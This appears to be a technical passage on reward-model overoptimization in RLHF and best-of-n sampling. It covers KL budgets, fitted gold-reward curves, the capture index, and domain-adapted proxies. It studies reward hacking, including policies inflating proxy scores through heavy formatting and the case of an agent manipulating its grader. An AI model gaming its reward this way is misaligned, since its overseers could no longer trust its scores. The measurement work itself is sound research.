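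Theory also suggests the two methods should behave similarly. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, best-of-n approaches the optimal policy under a KL constraint. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that these kinds of results assume bounded rewards and some regularity conditions.

The scale of the proxy's scores affects tilting but not best-of-n, as Sriraman and Block note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). In tilting, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Comparing tilted policies at equal KL removes this effect, but a proxy that gives a few responses extreme scores will still produce a different curve from one that ranks responses the same way but scores them more evenly.

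### Running reinforcement learning and logging it

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they estimate whether a response did better than expected. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward, and it limits how far each update moves the policy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses to each prompt, but it compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The variant Dr.GRPO leaves out the division.

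That division matters when a run uses a KL penalty. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss, after the division has cancelled the scale of the scores, so rescaling a proxy changes the penalty's relative strength in the other algorithms but not in GRPO. The same value of $\beta$ can therefore give a stronger or weaker penalty, relative to the reward, depending on the algorithm.

At each evaluation, the experimenter should log the following on a fixed set of prompts:

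- the mean proxy reward, before subtracting any penalty
- the mean gold reward
- the KL divergence from the starting policy
- the response length
- the responses themselves, so that a second gold model can score them later

The KL values that training software reports may not be suitable for plotting. Tang and colleagues note that RLHF systems estimate the divergence from samples and clip it. It is better to average the unclipped log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ over the evaluation responses. The report should also state whether the KL value is a total per response or an average per token, because a drift of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 200-token answer and 160 nats over an 800-token answer.

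Gold scoring should be frequent at the start, when the policy can move quickly. Wang, Du and colleagues had to repeat a pilot run because the policy passed 4 nats before the first evaluation, which left no early points to compare with best-of-n. They then evaluated 500 prompts every 10 steps. Over 600 steps this added about 30,000 responses to the 307,200 generated for training, an increase of about 10%. Evaluating after each of the first 10 steps would add only nine more rounds.

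Saving several checkpoints from each run is also useful. Wang, Du and colleagues kept only the last one, so when they later tested the policies for invented facts, they could not test earlier versions.

### How much KL reinforcement learning spends

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. They suggested that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

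Later experiments with reinforcement learning also produced large KL divergences. The policies of Wang, Du and colleagues ended between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, despite a KL penalty, while best-of-256 reached at most 4.5 nats. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained summarization policies with Dr.GRPO, and gold reward peaked at about 100 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of about $10^{44}$ to reach that divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites evidence that best-of-n often achieves a better win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

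Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, so best-of-n's lower KL does not make it the better optimizer. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak in gold reward. Since best-of-n is theoretically close to the KL-constrained optimum, much of reinforcement learning's extra KL probably comes from changes during training that the objective does not require.

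### Whether the KL penalty does more than stop training early

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "KL budget" for the distance that a KL penalty allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that some systems adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. A gold-reward experiment could use targets of 5, 20 and 80 nats, for example, to compare proxies at nearly equal KL.

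Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty strengths and found that gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier, so stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked equally well. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team warned that the result might depend on the training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update can go.

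Some later results fit this account. In the experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak with $\beta = 0.001$, but by no more than 0.007 with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.05. The stronger penalties apparently restrained the policy before gold reward could fall much, although the team ran only one seed at each of those two values. In the experiments of Ono and colleagues, a penalty of 0.01 was too weak to prevent a decline after 100 nats, and with a penalty of 0.001 gold reward collapsed. A value of $\beta$ that works in one setup may therefore fail in another.

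Other results suggest that the penalty can do more than stop training early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 policies on general instructions with and without a penalty, using early stopping in both cases. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the final answers. The penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest policy, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. Tuning the penalty strength gave the penalized runs some advantage, but they did better at all three sizes. Because the runs without a penalty were also stopped early, the penalty should have added little if that was its only effect.

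The same team also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. In theory, the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as with a single fixed penalty of strength $\beta/i$. But for a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy, no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets' tradeoff between gold reward and KL. The policy's win rate under the gold model was 62.2% with a fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Two runs with the same theoretical optimum can therefore end up with quite different gold rewards. However, resets require many more training steps, and they made almost no difference for one of the other three policies.

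The early-stopping result therefore seems specific to the setup of Gao and colleagues. A simple check is to train against one proxy with two or three penalty strengths and plot gold reward against KL. If the curves coincide, the penalty only determines where on the curve training stops. If they differ, the penalty also affects the policy that training finds.

A test of adapted reward models should include, for each proxy, at least one run with a weak penalty. Under a strong penalty, gold reward may level off only because the policy has stopped moving, so the plateau would be little evidence of the proxy's quality. The penalty may also fail to prevent overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common.

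### Choosing the horizontal axis

The natural axis for comparing proxies under best-of-n is n, because every proxy selects from the same pool and the selection is equally strict at each n. Plotting against the value of the KL formula instead only changes the spacing of the points. However, n has no equivalent in reinforcement learning.

Training steps are easy to record, and they show what a developer would get by training for a fixed time. Step counts are comparable between runs only when the algorithm, learning rate, batch size and penalty are the same. Even then, one proxy may move the policy further per step than another because its scores are more spread out.

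KL divergence reduces this problem, so it is the best main axis for comparing proxies under one reinforcement learning algorithm. It is less reliable across domains. For example, if the starting policy answers half of all German prompts in English, training can use 0.69 nats just to make it always answer in German, while an English run would not need this change.

KL is unsuitable for ranking different optimizers because it counts every change in the policy, whether or not the change affects reward. Suppose a policy learns to begin every answer with a greeting that it used to write 1% of the time, and nothing else changes. The divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, which is slightly more than for best-of-256, yet the answers are no better. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only a little.

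Wang, Du and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at the same KL divergence, 4 nats, and found that the two methods exploited the proxy to different degrees. They measured this with the capture index, which is the share of a rise in proxy reward that is not matched by a rise in gold reward. For a Qwen policy optimized against a Llama proxy, the index was 0.28 under best-of-n and −0.14 under reinforcement learning. The negative value means that gold reward rose more than proxy reward. For a Llama policy and a Qwen proxy, the index was higher under reinforcement learning, at 0.45, than under best-of-n, at 0.37.

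Proxy reward is a better axis for comparing optimizers because both optimize it. It works for comparing proxies only after they are recalibrated to gold units. Both axes then use the same units, and a point's distance below the line where gold gain equals proxy gain is the amount of proxy gain missing from gold.

### What best-of-n cannot reveal

Best-of-n only selects from responses the starting policy writes. Because the density $n u^{n-1}$ is never greater than n, best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million responses, a pool of 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has less than a one in four chance of containing one. A proxy could therefore greatly overrate such answers and still have a good best-of-n curve.

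Reinforcement learning can push a policy toward heavy formatting gradually. If slightly heavier formatting scores a little better, the policy writes more of it, and later batches contain even heavier examples. Wang, Du and colleagues found this pattern when they removed headings, lists and other formatting from responses and rescored them. For a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for none of the excess proxy reward at step 100 but 35% of it at step 600. Best-of-n showed no such effect, and its gold reward did not rise and then fall as n increased to 256.

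Best-of-n is therefore most useful for screening. If an adapted proxy loses its advantage over the source-only proxy by n = 256, there is little reason to use compute on reinforcement learning. If it keeps its advantage, that result applies only to answers the starting policy already writes, and only up to about 4.5 nats of KL divergence from that policy.

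## Fitting, reading and comparing the curves

A best-of-n experiment produces a gold score for every n, and a reinforcement learning run produces one for every checkpoint. Two fitted coefficients can summarize either curve by describing how fast gold reward rises at first and how soon it turns down. This makes it easier to compare proxies.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like a distance. They set the starting policy's gold reward to zero and fitted

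$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, with natural logarithms. Each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.

Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ for reinforcement learning, so the peaks are at

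$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}; \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, d^*_{\text{RL}}.$$

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs.

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15$, for example, a best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.67$, where the KL divergence is 7.1 nats (an n of about 3,300) and the gold reward is 1.07. The curve returns to zero at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

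For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the slope at the start of the curve, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the slope falls. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start. In this formula, $\alpha$ is easier to read as the gold reward at 1 nat, where $\log d$ is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which gives a finite initial slope, but it extrapolated much worse. A power of $d$ in place of $\log d$ worked best when the exponent was small, which makes the formula nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

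### Where the best-of-n shape comes from

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived the best-of-n shape for exponential tilting at low pressure:

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, p)}{\mathrm{sd}(p)},$$

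where $g$ is the true score and $p$ the proxy score. If $g$ has a standard deviation of one, $A$ is the correlation between the two scores times $\sqrt{2}$, so a correlation of 0.71 gives an $A$ of about 1.0. The second coefficient, $B$, plays the role of $-\beta$. It is zero if the scores are jointly normal, and it is negative if the true score tends to fall short of a straight-line relation among the responses that the proxy rates highly. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have curves that bend differently.

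Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in each of four sets of ratings and predicted the gain on the rest. Including $B$ reduced the average error by 6% to 34% compared with using $A$ alone. However, they checked the formula only up to 0.1 nats, which even best-of-2 usually exceeds, and the theory that explains the start of the curve doesn't explain where it peaks.

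Coefficients fitted to ratings of summaries predicted gains on machine translations better than assuming no gain, but adding some translation ratings cut the error from 0.0436 to 0.0259. Coefficients from one domain are therefore a rough guide to the curve in another, and cannot replace measuring it.

### Fitting and extrapolating

Both formulas are linear in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so ordinary least squares without an intercept can fit them. The experimenter regresses gold reward on $d$ and $d^2$ for best-of-n, or on $d$ and $d \log d$ for reinforcement learning. All the points on a best-of-n curve come from the same pool of responses, so their errors are strongly correlated and the regression's standard errors are too small. A better way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample the prompts many times, recomputing and refitting the whole curve each time.

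Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. Only then did they collect data up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from low to high KL, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the data when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a fit can't predict the gap between proxy and gold scores at higher optimization pressure.

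Extrapolating to a peak beyond the data is risky. Suppose a fit gives $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15 \pm 0.05$. The peak could then be anywhere from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ (an $n$ between 147 and about 24 million), with a height between 0.8 and 1.6. Experimenters should report a peak only when the data extend past it.

Some curves have no peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The best-of-n formula can produce all four. When $\alpha$ is positive, true reward rises and then falls if $\beta$ is positive, and rises throughout if $\beta$ is zero or negative. When $\alpha$ is negative, true reward falls throughout if $\beta$ is positive, and falls and then rises if $\beta$ is negative.

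Curves that rise and then fall remain common. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern with several reward models when best-of-n selected answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization even in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

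### How proxy size and data change the curve

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size. The peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so even a modest fall in $\beta$ changes it substantially. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, so the team could predict the peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes.

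Raychev and colleagues also found that larger proxies helped. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories, and they rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Among proxies that judged without reasoning first, doubling the size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, enough to win 69% of comparisons. This estimate comes from a six-coefficient model fitted to only 16 runs, so it should not be used as a general law. Among proxies that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter proxy did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

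Policy size had less effect on where gold reward peaked. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. When Raychev and colleagues used a proxy that reasoned before scoring, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The larger policy may have peaked earlier only because it moved further with each step.

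In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, more preference data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a clean trend. The threshold near 2,000 comparisons also appeared in the validation loss. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold.

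### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing law for data. In their theoretical model, there is a large set of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a relevant answer with probability $p$. The policy learns about rewards only from $M$ pairwise comparisons, and its average KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most $K$. Whatever the proxy or training method, the average gain in gold reward then satisfies

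$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first depends on the divergence $K$, because a policy can favour high rewards only by moving away from the starting policy. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This limit is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

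The second bound comes from the number of labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average no more than $2pM$ of those are relevant to a new prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives an average reward. The policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected advantage of that best draw is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

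The same limits hold for deterministic labels and for labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. The team also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that together achieve a gain within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound when $K$ and $p\sqrt{M}$ are large. The comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses when the labels are deterministic.

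The theory suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some information in the labels unused, and a larger one cannot add anything in this model. The bound levels off and never falls, so it limits how high a pressure curve can rise but doesn't predict a decline.

To test the dependence on $M$, the team trained Qwen3 proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on the test prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then fitted these peaks with a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, $\log M$, $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$.

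For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for this proxy, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted best, and its advantage over $\log M$ was statistically significant with deterministic labels.

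The near tie is unsurprising because $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole experiment. On that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly linear in $\log M$, so under either formula each tenfold increase in data adds a similar amount to the peak.

The experiment tests the shape of this relationship more than the theory behind it. Each fit had a free intercept and slope, so the results do not test the factor $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ or determine $p$. The team also increased $M$ by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from greater prompt variety. Gold scores on the four test prompts they examined were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of low scores.

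Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a simplified measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. In domain adaptation, labels from a distant source domain can be treated as having a small $p$ for target prompts. With $M = 100{,}000$, reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the label part of the bound from about $3.90\sigma$ to $3.26\sigma$, and lowers the KL divergence at which the bound levels off from 7.6 to 5.3 nats. Only the product $pM$ matters, so offsetting this reduction in $p$ would take a million source labels.

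This is an interpretation of the model, not a measurement, because nobody has estimated $p$ for a real pair of domains. Best-of-256 uses at most 4.55 nats, and at that divergence the bound is $3.02\sigma$ for both values of $p$. In the model, less relevant labels lower the limit only under stronger optimization, which suggests looking for a difference there.

### The capture index and the drop from the peak

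A fitted gold curve does not show how misleading the proxy score was, but the capture index does. Wang and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta g}{\Delta p},$$

where $\Delta p$ and $\Delta g$ are the gains in proxy and gold reward since optimization began, in the same units. If the proxy rises by 1.0 and gold by 0.6, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy's gain is missing from gold. An index of 0 means that the gains match, and an index of 1 means that gold has not improved at all. Above 1, gold is lower than at the start.

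The index covers everything since the start, so it reacts slowly. Suppose the proxy's gain in this example grows from 1.0 to 1.5 while gold's stays at 0.6. The overall index rises only to 0.6, but the index for this last stretch is 1 because gold did not improve. Computing the index between successive checkpoints as well makes it easier to see when gold stops improving.

A small proxy gain makes the index unreliable. If the proxy has risen by 0.10 and gold by 0.05 ± 0.05, the index could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compute it only when the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations. To compare runs at the same KL divergence, they interpolate the proxy and gold gains and then divide. Interpolating the index failed in one group of runs because an early checkpoint was below the cutoff and so had no index.

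Ordinary noise also raises the index. Without recalibration, a correlation of 0.71 between proxy and gold can by itself produce an index of 0.29. An adapted proxy might therefore have a lower index than a source-only proxy just because it correlates better with gold on target responses.

The drop from the peak is the highest gold reward on a curve minus the gold reward at the end. Noise inflates it, because the highest of many noisy points usually lies above its true value. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with no true decline, the raw maximum gave an average drop of 0.09 standard deviations. They reduced this to 0.02 by taking a checkpoint every 50 steps, averaging each with its two neighbours, and subtracting the mean of the last three points from the highest average. A drop of less than about 0.1 standard deviations from a raw maximum is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization.

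If gold reward levels off while the proxy keeps rising, the drop is zero but the capture index keeps growing. Neither measure is enough on its own to rank proxies. For example, a policy whose gold reward peaks at 1.5 and ends at 1.2 has a larger drop than one that rises to 1.0 and stays there, but it still ends with more gold reward. The main comparison should be gold reward at a stated pressure, with the drop and the capture index used to explain it.

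### Four patterns in a comparison of two proxies

An adapted proxy and a source-only proxy optimize the same starting policy, so both gold curves begin at zero. The benefit of adaptation first appears under light optimization, for example at n = 16. What matters then is how the adapted proxy's lead changes as pressure increases. If $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ are the adapted proxy's coefficients minus those of the source-only proxy, its lead under best-of-n is

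$$D(d) = d\,(\Delta\alpha - \Delta\beta\, d).$$

In the invented examples below, the source-only proxy has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15$, and every adapted proxy has $\alpha = 1.0$.

| Pattern | Adapted proxy's β | Lead at n = 16 | Lead at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain persists | 0.15 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| The gain shrinks | 0.22 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| The gain vanishes | 0.232 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
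| The gain reverses | 0.25 | +0.09 | −0.10 |

If the gain persists, adaptation helps at every pressure tested. If it shrinks, the adapted proxy is still the better choice, but its results under light optimization overstate the benefit under heavy optimization. If the gain vanishes, adaptation helps only under light optimization. If it reverses, adaptation does harm under heavy optimization.

The last three patterns can be stages of the same comparison. When $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta\beta$ are both positive, the lead grows until $d = \Delta\alpha/2\Delta\beta$, then shrinks, reaches zero at twice that distance and becomes negative. The "shrinking" gain in the table would reach zero at about n = 9,500. If an experiment stops too early, a reversal can therefore look like a smaller but lasting gain, so any conclusion should state the largest n or KL divergence tested. If adaptation lowers both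 coefficients, an adapted proxy can also start behind and later take the lead.

A lead can also grow simply because all the curves are rising, so it helps to compare it with the target-labelled proxy's lead. Suppose the adapted proxy leads the source-only proxy by 0.10 at n = 16 and 0.12 at n = 256, while the target-labelled proxy leads the source-only proxy by 0.20 and 0.40. Adaptation then recovers 50% of the possible gain at n = 16 but only 30% at n = 256, even though its lead has grown.

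### A reversal worked through

The last row of the table is worth following in detail. The adapted proxy has a larger $\alpha$ than the source-only proxy, 1.0 against 0.8, so it is better at first. It also has a larger $\beta$, 0.25 against 0.15, so its curve bends sooner. At n = 16, $d$ is 1.355, and the two gold rewards are

$$1.355\,(1.0 - 0.25 \times 1.355) = 0.90, \qquad 1.355\,(0.8 - 0.15 \times 1.355) = 0.81.$$

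The curves cross where $1.0 - 0.25d = 0.8 - 0.15d$, which gives $d = 2$, or an n of about 147.

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 147 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.43 |
| Source-only gold reward | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Adapted gold reward | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The adapted proxy's curve peaks exactly at the crossing, with a gold reward of 1.00. The source-only proxy's curve peaks later, at an n of about 3,300, with a gold reward of 1.07. A developer who can sample at most 16 responses per prompt should use the adapted proxy, but one who plans to optimize much harder should use the source-only proxy or stop early.

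An experiment that ended at n = 64 would have shown a gain from adaptation, though a shrinking one. At n = 256, the adapted proxy is behind by only 0.03, which could easily be mistaken for a tie. The reversal is obvious only at n = 1,000, and testing that far requires either a larger pool of responses or reinforcement learning.

### How uncertainty affects the verdict

The choice of prompts is one source of uncertainty. Because both proxies select from the same pool, the experimenter can compute the difference in gold reward for each prompt before averaging. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.032. The reversal of 0.10 at n = 1,000 is more than three standard errors from zero, but the deficit of 0.03 at n = 256 is less than one. Bringing that deficit to two standard errors would take about 5,000 prompts. To get an interval for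 the whole curve or for the crossing point, the experimenter can resample prompts repeatedly and recompute both curves from each resample.

Adding prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose gold reward at n = 1,000 varies between proxy seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08. With five seeds for each proxy, the difference between the two proxies' averages has a standard error of 0.05, and the same reversal is only about two standard errors from zero. An interval for the adaptation method therefore has to account for variation across both seeds and prompts, and Wang and colleagues resample both where they have several seeds.

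Which of two policies looks better can depend on a single checkpoint, as it did when the curves crossed in an experiment by Raychev and colleagues. They trained one policy against an off-the-shelf proxy and another against the same kind of proxy that had been trained on gold labels. Both proxies reasoned before giving a verdict. The policy with the trained proxy peaked at 803 Elo points under the gold model, and the other peaked at 542. At step 450 the policy with the trained proxy led by 577 to 414, but at step 460 it trailed by 501 to 542. Each curve came from a single run, so the late crossing may be noise. The trained proxy's policy had clearly declined from its peak, but opposite results at two neighbouring checkpoints are not enough to tell which policy was better by the end.

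Choosing each peak by its gold score adds another bias, because a noisier curve, or one with more checkpoints, is more likely to have a high value by luck. One remedy is to choose n or the checkpoint on half of the test prompts and report gold reward on the other half. Raychev and colleagues instead reselected the peak in each of 200 resamples and also averaged each run's five best checkpoints. In eight comparisons between two proxy designs, one design had the higher peak seven times, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only five times. These intervals may be too narrow, because the resampling treated comparisons that shared a prompt as independent and did not include variation between training runs.

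Splitting the prompts removes the luck, but finding the peak still requires gold scores, which a developer in an unlabelled domain doesn't have. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the best n also needs true rewards. Gold reward at the peak is therefore what a proxy could achieve if someone knew when to stop. A more realistic comparison fixes the stopping point in advance, or chooses it with source labels only, and then scores both policies there. In the worked example, the adapted proxy would score 0.09 higher if the rule stopped at n = 16, but the source-only proxy would score 0.10 higher if it stopped at n = 1,000.

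## Why gold reward stops rising or falls

The fitted coefficients describe a pressure curve but don't explain it. The explanation matters for adaptation because a method can remove one kind of proxy error and leave another.

Researchers usually discuss the causes in terms of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for luck. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, optimization increases a feature that correlates with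 quality but doesn't cause it. In adversarial Goodhart, the optimized agent manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their coefficients, attributing the gap between the proxy's slope and gold's slope $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of the bend $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart on a curve. They considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found no text addressed to the grader in their policies' answers either, but those policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

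### Selecting for noise

Suppose the proxy score $P$ is the gold score $G$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $p$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(p - \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

If gold and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score 2 points above average, and noise accounts for the other 2 points. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for noise with a distribution of any shape, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range.

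The relation is a straight line with a positive slope, so gold reward cannot fall. It does slow down as n grows, because the highest of n normal draws rises slowly, as in the model of Aouad and colleagues. With both variances equal to 1, the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.71, and best-of-n gives these gains:

| n | 4 | 16 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 1.46 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
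| Gold gain | 0.73 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

Going from 1 response to 16 adds 1.25 to gold reward, and going from 16 to 256 adds only 0.75.

Pure noise is easy to recognize because it produces a straight line when gold gain is plotted against proxy gain. Without recalibration, the capture index (the share of proxy gain missing from gold) stays at 0.5 in this example as n grows. If the index rises with optimization pressure, something other than this kind of noise is contributing.

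Noise also makes the proxy less useful for ranking the responses already selected. In the example, the correlation between proxy and gold reward drops from 0.71 among all responses to about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly.

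### How the tail of the error shapes the curve

Other error distributions can produce a plateau or a decline. To show this for best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, define $Q(u)$ as the average gold reward of responses at proxy quantile $u$, where $u = 0.99$ means that a response outscores 99% of responses to the same prompt. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

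As n grows, the weight moves towards the top-ranked responses, and at n = 256 the top 1% carry 92% of it. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than $Q$, so gold reward can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point, but this is safe to assume only when $Q$ also has at most one. An experimenter can estimate $Q$ from the stored pool by averaging gold scores at each proxy rank. If the top few ranks have lower gold scores than the ranks just below them, stricter selection will eventually lower gold reward.

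Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. To reach a proxy score of 5, a response with a gold score of 0 needs an error of 5, while a response with a gold score of 1 needs an error of only 4. The table shows how many times more likely the better response is to receive a given proxy score under three error distributions.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
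|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 6 trillion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

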